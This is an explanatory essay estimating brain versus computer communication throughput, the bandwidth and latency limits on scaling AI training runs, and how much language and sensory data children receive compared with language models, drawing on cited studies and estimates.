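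Computers have since moved well into the range estimated for the brain. NVIDIA reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS from 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre in Dallas, the top result on the November 2025 Graph500 list. That is 18 times Sequoia's speed and nearly two thirds of the highest estimate for the brain. Better software accounts for part of the gain. The same data centre's entry on the previous list used half as many servers but ran at less than a third of the speed. NVIDIA credits a redesign that lets the AI chips send messages to one another without going through the servers' ordinary processors.

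The price of brain-level TEPS has fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 it estimated that matching the brain's TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and guessed that the price would drop below $100 within seven to fourteen years. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for each H100, the Dallas machine would cost about $29,000 an hour. Brain-level TEPS would then cost $1,300 to $45,000 an hour, about a quarter of the 2015 estimate. Rental prices include the owner's profit, and H100s were not designed for searching networks, but neither is likely to explain a shortfall this large.

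### Is a spike one traversed edge?

These comparisons assume that a signal crossing a synapse is equivalent to a computer following one edge. A neuron's signal, or spike, is the same every time, so its timing carries most of its information. For a neuron that fires about once a second, timing accurate to a millisecond carries about 11 bits. AI Impacts points out that doubling the precision adds only one bit. Identifying one node in a network of 2.2 trillion, the size NVIDIA used, takes 41 bits, so by this measure a spike carries less information than a traversed edge.

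According to AI Impacts, the benchmark's nodes also have far fewer links than the brain's neurons, about 32 each compared with several thousand. A neuron sends the same spike to all its synapses, while a computer running the benchmark has to follow each link separately. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, their spikes carry only about 0.14 terabytes per second in total, a twenty-fifth of one H100's memory bandwidth.

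A computer imitating the brain would also have to look up the strength of every synapse that a spike reaches. At one byte per synapse, this would take between 18 and 640 terabytes per second, or the memory bandwidth of 5 to 190 H100s. But storing all the strengths would take more than 2,000 H100s, which together have over ten times the bandwidth required. So the size of the memory would probably be a tighter limit than its speed. This estimate leaves out communication inside neurons, as AI Impacts did, and assumes that the computer stores each neuron's synapses together so that it can read them in one go.

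Carlsmith's communication method estimates the brain's throughput in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It multiplies this estimate by the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in supercomputers, assuming that brains have a similar ratio. The result is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least ten times his central figure. A rougher comparison with a V100 chip gives only 10^14 FLOP/s.

The supercomputer estimate uses a ratio of about 500 FLOP/s per TEPS. Fugaku's ratio is about 2,000, which would make the estimate of the brain's speed four times higher. The Dallas machine's ratio is about 40,000 if we count its peak on 8-bit numbers, which would make the estimate 80 times higher. Since the brain is the same in all three cases, the result depends mostly on how engineers chose to balance their machines, and the method deserves little weight.

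### Splitting a training run across many chips

Training uses a chip more fully than writing text for one user does, because the training text is already known and the chip can process thousands of its tokens together. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. Developers divide the work among them in four ways.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, the set of tokens that the model processes before each update. The groups then combine their proposed changes so that every copy makes the same update. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter for each update, or about 280 gigabytes for Chinchilla at two bytes per number.

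This supports Langford's criticism of treating the internet as one giant computer. A home connection in 2008 received about a megabyte a second, so sending the changes from a single training step would have taken more than three days. Chinchilla's training took at least 470,000 steps, which would have taken over 4,000 years at that rate, so bandwidth between machines is clearly the main limit in such a cluster.

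Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. It needs little communication, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties. If a batch moves through eight chips as one piece, only one chip works at a time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle time to 18 per cent of the total. But each chip must then reread its parameters for every piece, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time by filling the gaps with calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

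Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, so this method needs the most frequent communication. Developers normally use it only between chips joined by the fastest links.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only one or a few of them for each token. The experts are on different chips, and a small routing program sends each token to the right ones.

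Developers get the best results by combining these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips. Doubling all three would use eight times as many chips and roughly double each method's traffic, whereas increasing one method eightfold could multiply its traffic by eight.

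### Where efficient training stops

Even the best combination of ways to split the work across chips becomes less efficient as training runs grow. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute, so finishing it in the same time takes a hundred times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much per step and works on smaller pieces of each matrix. Halving the side of a square matrix cuts the arithmetic of a multiplication to an eighth but the data it moves only to a quarter. When an H100 multiplies square matrices less than about 900 numbers across, its processor has to wait for data from memory.

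Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find how large a three-month training run could get before bandwidth became a serious constraint. They defined the limit as the point where each chip does less than 80 per cent of the useful work it could do alone. For H100s in standard servers, they estimated the limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 40 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit around the start of 2028.

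For the older A100, the limit was higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. An H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100 server, but has only about twice the memory and network bandwidth. The H100 would still finish most runs sooner, but it needs larger pieces of work to be fully used, so its efficiency starts to fall at a smaller training scale.

Nobody has tested these limits with a real training run, which would take millions of chips. The simulator assumes that chips never fail, and small errors in its inputs have large effects because the achievable compute varies roughly with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. The authors trust their simple formulas only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The small difference between the A100 and the H100 is therefore more reliable as an illustration of why bandwidth has to keep up with throughput than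 as a forecast.

### The latency wall

Past the efficiency limit, a developer can still train larger models by wasting more hardware. Latency sets a stricter limit, because some operations have to happen one after another and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share it. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurements, an A100 took at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even tiny matrices. They doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for messages between chips.

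Epoch AI derives the wall for a model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens:

1. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. That makes 480 in a row, or at least 4.3 milliseconds per step.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens a step, the model can train on about 7.3 × 10^15 tokens.
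4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.
5. By the 6ND formula, training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Adding chips doesn't help at this point, because the 480 multiplications must still run one after another. This limit doesn't affect present models. A typical multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond, over a hundred times the minimum.

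The wall is about 40,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, and also above the roughly 10^30 FLOP needed for the brain-sized network in the previous section. On the baseline estimates, developers could train such a network in three months, but only inefficiently.

### Larger batches

Larger batches would help with both limits, because the model takes fewer steps and each step has more work to share out. But a batch is only a sample from which the training program estimates how to change the parameters. Once the estimate is precise enough, more tokens add little. Researchers call the size at which returns start to diminish rapidly the critical batch size. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote, the loss falls at each step by

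M / (1 + c/b)

where b is the batch size, c is the critical size and M is the fall from an infinitely large batch. A batch of the critical size gets half of M, and one ten times larger gets 91 per cent. The critical size should grow as a model improves, because it takes more examples to detect smaller errors.

The limit depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. In their main estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI also tried a steeper rule, under which the critical size is 17.75 × D^0.47 for a run on D tokens. This gives about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's, close to the batches developers used, but over 100 million at the efficiency limit. Batches that large raise the limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

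*Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. But it notes that the steeper rule comes from experiments on a model with only 302 million parameters. Applying that rule at the efficiency limit means assuming it holds for models about 50,000 times larger.

Other experiments give mixed support. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In both models, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. For the smaller model, starting with small batches and enlarging them during training gave slightly better results than the original run, with 43 per cent fewer steps. That is a useful saving, but the levelling off gives some reason to doubt that batches can keep growing as training runs get longer.

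*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best achievable loss of a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens changed by no more than 0.004 as the batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The steeper rule puts the critical batch size for a run of that length at about 900,000 tokens. Better training methods may therefore allow larger batches than the rule suggests, although the two studies define the critical batch size differently.

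More experiments on large models would help settle this, but they are expensive. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that high costs have severely limited research on the best batch size. Here a shortage of compute slows the search for a better algorithm, as the indirect hardware claim predicts.

Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers, so that fewer operations must happen in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found very little research on how much this would reduce performance.

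### Faster links, distant sites and scarce memory

Standard H100 servers join eight chips with very fast links and use a slower network between servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated what would happen if the fast links covered the whole cluster, and if every delay were ten times shorter:

| H100 cluster | Efficiency limit for a three-month run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
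| Fast links everywhere | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Improving the links or shortening the delays alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, while doing both helps by a factor of more than 2,000. Manufacturers have made progress on the links, and NVIDIA now sells racks in which 72 chips share them. Delays are harder to shorten. Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property.

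Training at several sites at once lets a developer use more electricity than one place can supply. Data parallelism suits this arrangement best, because the sites need to exchange results only once per step. If a step takes ten seconds, exchanging Chinchilla's 280 gigabytes would require a connection of about 220 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of long-distance optical fibre. But light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, longer than a whole step at the latency wall. Distant sites can therefore add throughput to runs of today's size, but they can't get a run past the wall unless each site takes many steps between exchanges.

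The memory has also become scarce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it, and in 2026 demand from AI companies has exceeded what they can produce. The shortage limits how many AI chips manufacturers can finish and raises the price of those chips, but it doesn't slow the chips already in use. It probably does the most harm to companies that serve long conversations, because the stored results of each conversation take up memory that could have served another user.

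### Higher costs or a limit on ability?

When people use a finished model, bandwidth affects the speed and price of its answers, not their content. Speed can matter a great deal, since a model that generates 48 tokens a second takes almost six hours to reason through a million tokens before answering. A provider can shorten this by dividing the parameters among several chips that read their shares at the same time, but it has to pay for those chips.

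In training, too, a shortage of bandwidth mostly makes larger runs more expensive, but they remain possible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that beyond the efficiency limit, the useful work per chip falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the speed of a run would then take about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips instead of twice as many.

Companies may run out of money before they reach the bandwidth limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, and even one at the efficiency limit would cost about $20 billion. Cheaper computing would make bandwidth a more important limit, since companies could afford runs large enough to reach it.

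Only the latency wall is a true cap, and it applies to a fixed training time and method. Training for six months instead of three would raise it fourfold, as would doubling the batch size if the model still learned as much from each token. Training a model at this limit would take 7 × 10^15 tokens, about 5,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on, so developers could easily run short of text long before they reached the latency limit.

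## How much data people and language models learn from

Whether people learn from less data than language models depends on what counts as data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words. People learn to talk from far fewer words, which is the usual evidence that language models learn inefficiently. But if everything a child sees, hears and touches also counts, a four-year-old has received about as many bytes as a large language model.

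### Words heard and read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank set rough bounds on how much language reaches a person. A child hears about a million words a month in a very talkative home and about 100,000 in a quiet one. By the age of five, the child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words. Over twelve waking hours a day, the rate ranges from under five words a minute to about 46.

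At the higher rate, a 20-year-old has heard over 200 million words. Someone who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in about 10 million more a year. Frank puts the rough upper limit at about 400 million words for a 20-year-old who has read at this pace for ten to fifteen years.

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears in five years by recording a sample, counting the words and scaling up. Frank's upper figure draws partly on a project that recorded much of the speech in one boy's home during his first three years. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) uses BabyView, a newer collection of recordings from cameras that young children wear at home. One program transcribes the speech and another labels who is talking.

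The BabyView transcripts provide a rough check on Frank's range. Those from twenty English-speaking families contain about 2.8 million tokens. The whole collection, which includes other families, has about 1,500 hours of video, so these twenty families averaged at least 1,900 tokens per recorded hour. At twelve waking hours a day, that would be 700,000 tokens a month or more, near the top of the range. The true average is probably lower, because families choose when to turn the camera on and the transcripts include the child's own speech.

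A deliberately excessive estimate doesn't change much either. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, which comes to 105 million words in four years. Frank's upper bound for the same age is 48 million.

### How much text the models read

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, from a collection of roughly 500 billion. Frank uses the larger number. Meta trained the biggest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion in 2024. In 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, though Meta's total includes images. These are among the largest published totals, but many companies keep theirs secret. Feng and colleagues give 1 to 10 trillion words as a typical range for modern models.

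The table below converts tokens to words at three quarters of a word each and compares the results with Frank's upper bounds.

| Model | Words of training text | Multiple of a five-year-old's 60 million | Multiple of a well-read 20-year-old's 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 3,800 | 560 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 18,000 | 2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 11 trillion | 190,000 | 28,000 |
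| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 450,000 | 68,000 |

The multiples are ten times larger for a five-year-old from a quiet home. Frank estimated that models learn from 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as people do. The gap has since grown, because developers have collected more text while children hear about as much as they always did. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 260,000 years to finish Llama 3.1's training text.

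These multiples compare the amount of language that children and models receive, but what they learn from it also differs. Llama 3.1 can write computer programs and answer exam questions in law and medicine, so some of its training text taught it things that no child knows. But Frank points out that even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school. A child can therefore get this far on some ten million words, with help from whatever it is born with, its other senses and the people who talk to it. So a shortage of words can't be the only reason a machine does worse than a child at such a task.

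### LeCun's sum

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found a company that trains models on video, thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. The sum for the child goes like this:

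1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds.
2. Each of the two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, has about a million fibres. If a fibre carries one byte a second, the sensory input rate from both eyes is 2 megabytes a second.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

Llama 3.1's training text takes up about 7 × 10^13 bytes, at four and a half bytes per token, so the child and the model take in roughly the same amount of data.

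LeCun used to estimate that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest language models, according to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which gives the child about 10^15 bytes, and that the models' text came to 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. He has since lowered the rate per fibre by a factor of ten and raised his estimate of the text by a factor of five, which together remove the 50-fold difference.

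### What leaves the eye

Recordings from real retinas provide the best check on the rate. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, placed guinea pig retinas on a grid of electrodes and showed them natural scenes with various kinds of motion. They measured how much information each type of ganglion cell sent (the fibres of these cells make up the optic nerve). They then used estimates of how many cells of each type the retina has to calculate a total. They estimated that about 100,000 cells together send 875,000 bits a second, or roughly one byte a second per cell.

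A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells as a guinea pig's, so Live Science puts its output at roughly 10 million bits a second. Two eyes would then send about 2.5 megabytes a second, which supports LeCun's later figure and would make his earlier one about eight times too high. The estimate assumes that human cells behave like a guinea pig's and that each cell's signal is independent of the others. If neighbouring cells send some of the same information, the true rate is lower. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity, puts the retina's output at only a million bits a second.

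In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that an optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second, with a million fibres each firing 50 times a second at 2 bits per spike. Only very strong stimuli make the cells fire that fast. LeCun's earlier rate of 80 million bits a second for each eye would have required a child's eyes to work near this limit throughout the child's waking life.

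*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates how much data a child must take in each second to match the amount a given model trained on. The largest version of the first Llama trained on 22.4 × 10^12 bits of text, counting 16 bits per token. A three-year-old who has been awake twelve hours a day has been awake for 47 million seconds, so the child would need about 474,000 bits a second to match it. Two human retinas send some 40 times that. Training sets have grown tenfold since then, which raises the required rate to a few million bits a second, still below the measured output of the eyes.

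The child's total is much larger if signals are counted at the sense organs. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* assumes that each of the eye's 130 million light receptors sends 10 bits a second, adds the other senses, and arrives at about 159 petabytes (1.59 × 10^17 bytes) by the age of thirty, almost all of it from vision. Readers replied that the retina discards most of this data before it reaches the brain. The post's author recalculated from 10 million bits a second, allowing for sleep, and got 0.78 petabytes, about a two-hundredth of the original figure.

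### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also measured how much information people use when they do something. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits a second.

Other skills give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for around 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or 5 bits a second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports a range of about 5 to 20 bits a second across the studies, although Zheng and Meister's paper lists reading, speaking and recognising objects at 28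 to 50. These differences are tiny compared with the rate at which the senses gather information. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million cones in an eye, the receptors for daylight and colour, can transmit 270 bits a second. Together, the cones can transmit more than 10^9 bits a second, a hundred million times the typist's output.

At 10 bits a second, a child's first four years of waking life come to about 70 megabytes. LeCun's estimate for the same four years is more than a million times larger. Yet 70 megabytes is enough to hold all the speech a child hears by age four, which at one bit per character comes to about 30 megabytes even for Frank's most talked-to child.

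*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. It includes pressing the right key but not pressing it a little harder. The figure therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to a task. It would limit learning only if people learned nothing except what they attend to and could report.

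Zheng and Meister think this is close to the truth. They calculate that someone who absorbed information at a memory champion's rate, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They cite an experiment on kittens in reply to the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Edges in an ordinary room span 180 degrees of orientation, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

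The reply's figure of 2 bits assumes that the brain already knows to look for the directions of edges. A learner without that knowledge would have to find out which features of a picture are worth measuring, which takes far more data. A child also learns faces, places and how to catch a ball, and we can infer little from the stripes about how much information those take. Zheng and Meister show that a great deal of sensory input can leave behind a very small change, but not that everything a child learns fits into 10 bits a second.

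### What people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, estimated how much stays in memory, and Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory*, explains the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a faint memory would raise the score. He subtracted lucky guesses by comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, then divided what remained by the study time, which gave about 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

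Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Four years of waking life at the same rate would give about 14 megabytes. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, estimated the information in each part of what an English speaker knows about the language, including the sounds, the words and their meanings, and the grammar. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits in total, or about 1,900 bits a day if a person learned all of it by the age of eighteen.

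The brain seems able to store far more than people remember. Zheng and Meister estimate that 10^14 synapses with about 5 bits each could hold about 50 terabytes, over 100,000 times Landauer's lifetime total. Landauer speculated that this spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. The title of his follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), makes clear that his total does not measure the brain's capacity.

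### Raw signal, compressed signal and memory

The table sets these figures beside the same kinds of quantity for Llama 3.1.

| Quantity | Basis | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the eyes' cones, by age four | 10^9 bits per second | 7 × 10^15 |
| Signals in the optic nerves, by age four | LeCun's earlier rate, 20 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Signals in the optic nerves, by age four | LeCun's later rate, 2 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10^14 |
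| Llama 3.1's training text | 15 trillion tokens at 4.5 bytes | 7 × 10^13 |
| The same text, compressed | 2.8 bits per token | 5 × 10^12 |
| Llama 3.1's parameters | 405 billion at 2 bytes | 8 × 10^11 |
| Speech heard by age four, written down | Frank's bounds, 6 bytes per word | 3 × 10^7 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Information used in tasks, by age four | 10 bits per second | 7 × 10^7 |
| Information remembered, by age four | Landauer's 2 bits per second | 1.4 × 10^7 |
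| An adult's knowledge of English | Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.5 × 10^6 |

The figures for a four-year-old alone differ by a factor of about 500 million, almost entirely because they measure different things: the raw signal that arrives, the smaller signal that would remain after perfect compression, and the information the learner keeps.

A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text, because tokens to which the model assigns high probability take few bits to store. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss, converted to bits. The loss of 1.95 in the earlier example is 2.8 bits, while a token takes about 36 bits as ordinary text. Llama 3.1's training text would therefore compress to about a thirteenth of its raw size.

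Sound and pictures can be compressed much more. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, nearly 200 times the 8 million or so that Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives for a high-quality YouTube stream. The eye and brain also reduce the data they receive. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it, and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. At 10,000 bits a second, four years of seeing come to about 70 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train any large model.

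Even a perfectly compressed recording would contain much that isn't worth learning. Compression removes what is predictable, such as another look at the same bedroom wall, but it has to keep unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a windy day. A learner can ignore the leaves, which is one reason people retain so much less than they see.

Counting words is the right way to test the claim that present methods learn language inefficiently, because it compares the same kind of input for the child and the model. The child's visual data may help explain the difference, but it doesn't add to the word count. Counting the data that reaches the brain is the right way to test the claim that a model trained on text has missed most of what a child experiences, since the child can't learn from signals the retina discards.

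The amount people remember helps in estimating how much storage a human-like machine would need. Merkle concluded that little more hardware than people had in 1988 might be enough, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". That may be right about storage, but it doesn't cover the data needed for training, because a learner may have to see a great deal to work out which small part to keep.

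### Is text alone enough?

In the version Le records, LeCun draws the stronger conclusion from his calculation that a machine can't learn how the world works from text, because text is too scarce and carries too little information per second. He expects video to do better.

The calculation supports this conclusion less than it used to. When the child had 50 times as much data as the model, LeCun could argue from quantity alone. Now that the totals are about equal, the argument has to be that a byte of video carries information that a byte of text does not. That may well be true, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as how a towel folds or how far a full cup can tilt before it spills.

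But byte counts understate the value of text, because a writer has already left out the irrelevant detail. "The glass fell off the table and broke" takes about 40 bytes, whereas a few seconds of video showing it take millions, nearly all of them about the light, the carpet and the wallpaper. People born blind receive none of the 10^14 bytes in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up to reason, hold jobs and talk sensibly about things they can't see. Their case shows that human intelligence doesn't depend on a vast quantity of visual data, but not that text alone would be enough, since they also have touch, hearing and the ability to move around.

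LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but says that self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts a missing part of its data from the rest, needs redundancy. Language models are trained this way when they predict the next token. His argument is reasonable, because nobody could learn anything from a video in which each frame was unrelated to the one before. Redundant data is useful until the learner has found the pattern, and after that more of the same adds little. We don't know how much of a child's 10^14 bytes comes before that point, so we can't use the total to work out how much text the child's visual experience is worth.

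LeCun also does not think that today's models would reach human level if developers just gave them video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Developers have tried cutting frames into small squares and treating them like words, but he thinks this does not work very well. In an example of his reported by The Next Web, anyone can predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. A model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurred average.

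His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to summarise a scene and another to predict the next summary. The summary should keep what is predictable, such as the fall, and leave out the drops. The training method has to stop the first network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun also says that human-level AI will need a few more conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, video is necessary but is not yet the main limit, because a laboratory with plenty of it would gain little without a better way to learn from it.

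## Why children learn language from so few words

A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words at most, while developers train language models on trillions. If children need fewer words because their data is better, laboratories need different data, but if the reason is how children learn, laboratories need better algorithms, and adding more text is an expensive substitute.

Researchers can't raise children on altered speech to test how they learn language, but they can train a language model on altered text. "There's no animal model of language," the computational linguist Isabel Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine (2025), and she called language models the first thing on which anyone can run such experiments. In this method, called controlled rearing, researchers keep the model the same, change its training text and see what difference that makes.

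### Better input

Adults talk to small children in short sentences that get harder as the child grows. Perhaps this kind of speech is ideal training text. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested the idea in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, using the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. They trained one copy on real conversations with children from the CHILDES archive, a second on conversations generated by GPT-4, and a third on a mixture of speech, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train models on a human-sized amount of text. Each copy was trained on about 24.5 million words, with up to twenty passes through them.

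The grammar test uses pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The meaning test measures how well the model's estimates of the similarity between two words agree with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Training text | Grammar, per cent correct | Agreement on word similarity |
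|---|---|---|
| Speech with children | 77.8 | 0.24 |
| Conversations by GPT-4 | 79.4 | 0.41 |
| BabyLM mixture | 81.8 | 0.42 |

Real speech with children came last on both tests. In a related set of runs, the order of the conversations hardly mattered. Models that read them from the youngest child to the oldest scored 73.5 per cent on grammar, compared with 74.2 in reverse order and 74.8 in random order. Shuffling the lines within each conversation did slightly more harm, at least with GPT-4's text, where the grammar score fell from 80.7 to 79.0. The researchers concluded that children learn from their data much more efficiently than models do, and that the data itself is no better.

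GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it wrote its conversations, so comparing them with parents' speech is slightly unfair. The BabyLM mixture had no such advantage and still did best. A more serious limitation is that a transcript leaves out the scene. "Put it in there" is nearly useless as text, but a toddler holding a block over a box can learn from it. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that the words adults choose are special by themselves, but leaves open whether the words and the scene together are.

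In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues used the BabyView transcripts to test how much a model learns from the speech in real homes. They trained a separate model on each of the twenty families' transcripts, which averaged 142,000 tokens, and another on all 2.8 million tokens. GPT-2's average grammar score was 55.2 per cent for single families and 67.1 per cent for the full collection. The improvement seems to come more from the quantity of speech than from its variety, because training on the largest family's transcript, at about 725,000 tokens, produced a score of 58.1 per cent, while training on a mixture of all twenty families cut to the same length produced 56.6 per cent.

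The model's world knowledge did not improve with more data. On a test of choosing which of two statements makes sense in a described situation, it scored 50.2 per cent after training on single families and 50.1 per cent after training on all of them, about what guessing would produce. A child in a quiet home takes about two years to hear that much speech, and by then knows a good deal about what happens when a cup is dropped, having learned very little of it from being told. Feng and colleagues suggest that books and life outside the home might supply more of what the transcripts lack.

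Models trained on some families' speech scored several points higher than models trained on other transcripts of about the same length. It's hard to say why, because the researchers checked 175 features of the language, such as the variety of word combinations, against only 25 datasets, and some of those features will match the scores by luck. They also found that a model's probabilities for words predicted the age at which children learn those words no better than a simple count of how often each word occurs. So even a model trained on the language children hear may not be learning the way they do.

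### Sight and the other senses

Video can supply the scene that a transcript leaves out. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six months and two years. That is about one per cent of the child's waking hours in that period.

Their model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other turns a transcribed sentence into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the sentence come from the same moment, and less alike when they don't. After training on many pairs, the list for "ball" ends up close to the lists for frames that contain balls. In tests, the researchers gave the model a word and four pictures, and it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for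 guessing.

Jess Sullivan, a developmental psychologist who helped collect the footage, had believed that learning a word's meaning required specific machinery built into the mind. She told Scientific American that she now saw it was possible without such machinery "in at least one case". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, the result suggests that some parts of language may need no innate understanding.

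It is right to limit the claim to "some parts". Lake told Washington Square News (2024) that the model has a smaller vocabulary than a typical two-year-old and can't touch, taste or learn actively. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist quoted in Language Hat's *AI Language Learning Whee*, compared it to a dog or a parrot that learns names for objects. He said it could learn "doll" from a recurring shape, but asked how it would learn that the same object is also a "toy", "this" or "it". A picture does little to teach those words, because the choice among them depends on how the speaker is talking about the object.

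The headcam model shows that a machine can learn nouns from what one child saw and heard. The explanation also depends on seeing making the rest of language easier to learn, which the model doesn't show. The BabyLM organisers tested this more directly by letting entrants train models on 2.9 million pictures along with the usual 100 million words, about half of which were captions to the pictures. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own two image models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Those two models averaged 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tasks, while GPT-2, trained on the same number of words without pictures, averaged 55.4.

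Pictures therefore barely helped, at least in this form. But a web caption describes a photograph to a stranger, whereas a parent names what the child is looking at. The organisers also supplied the pictures through an image network that they didn't train along with the language model, and one of the year's prize-winning papers argued that this held entrants back.

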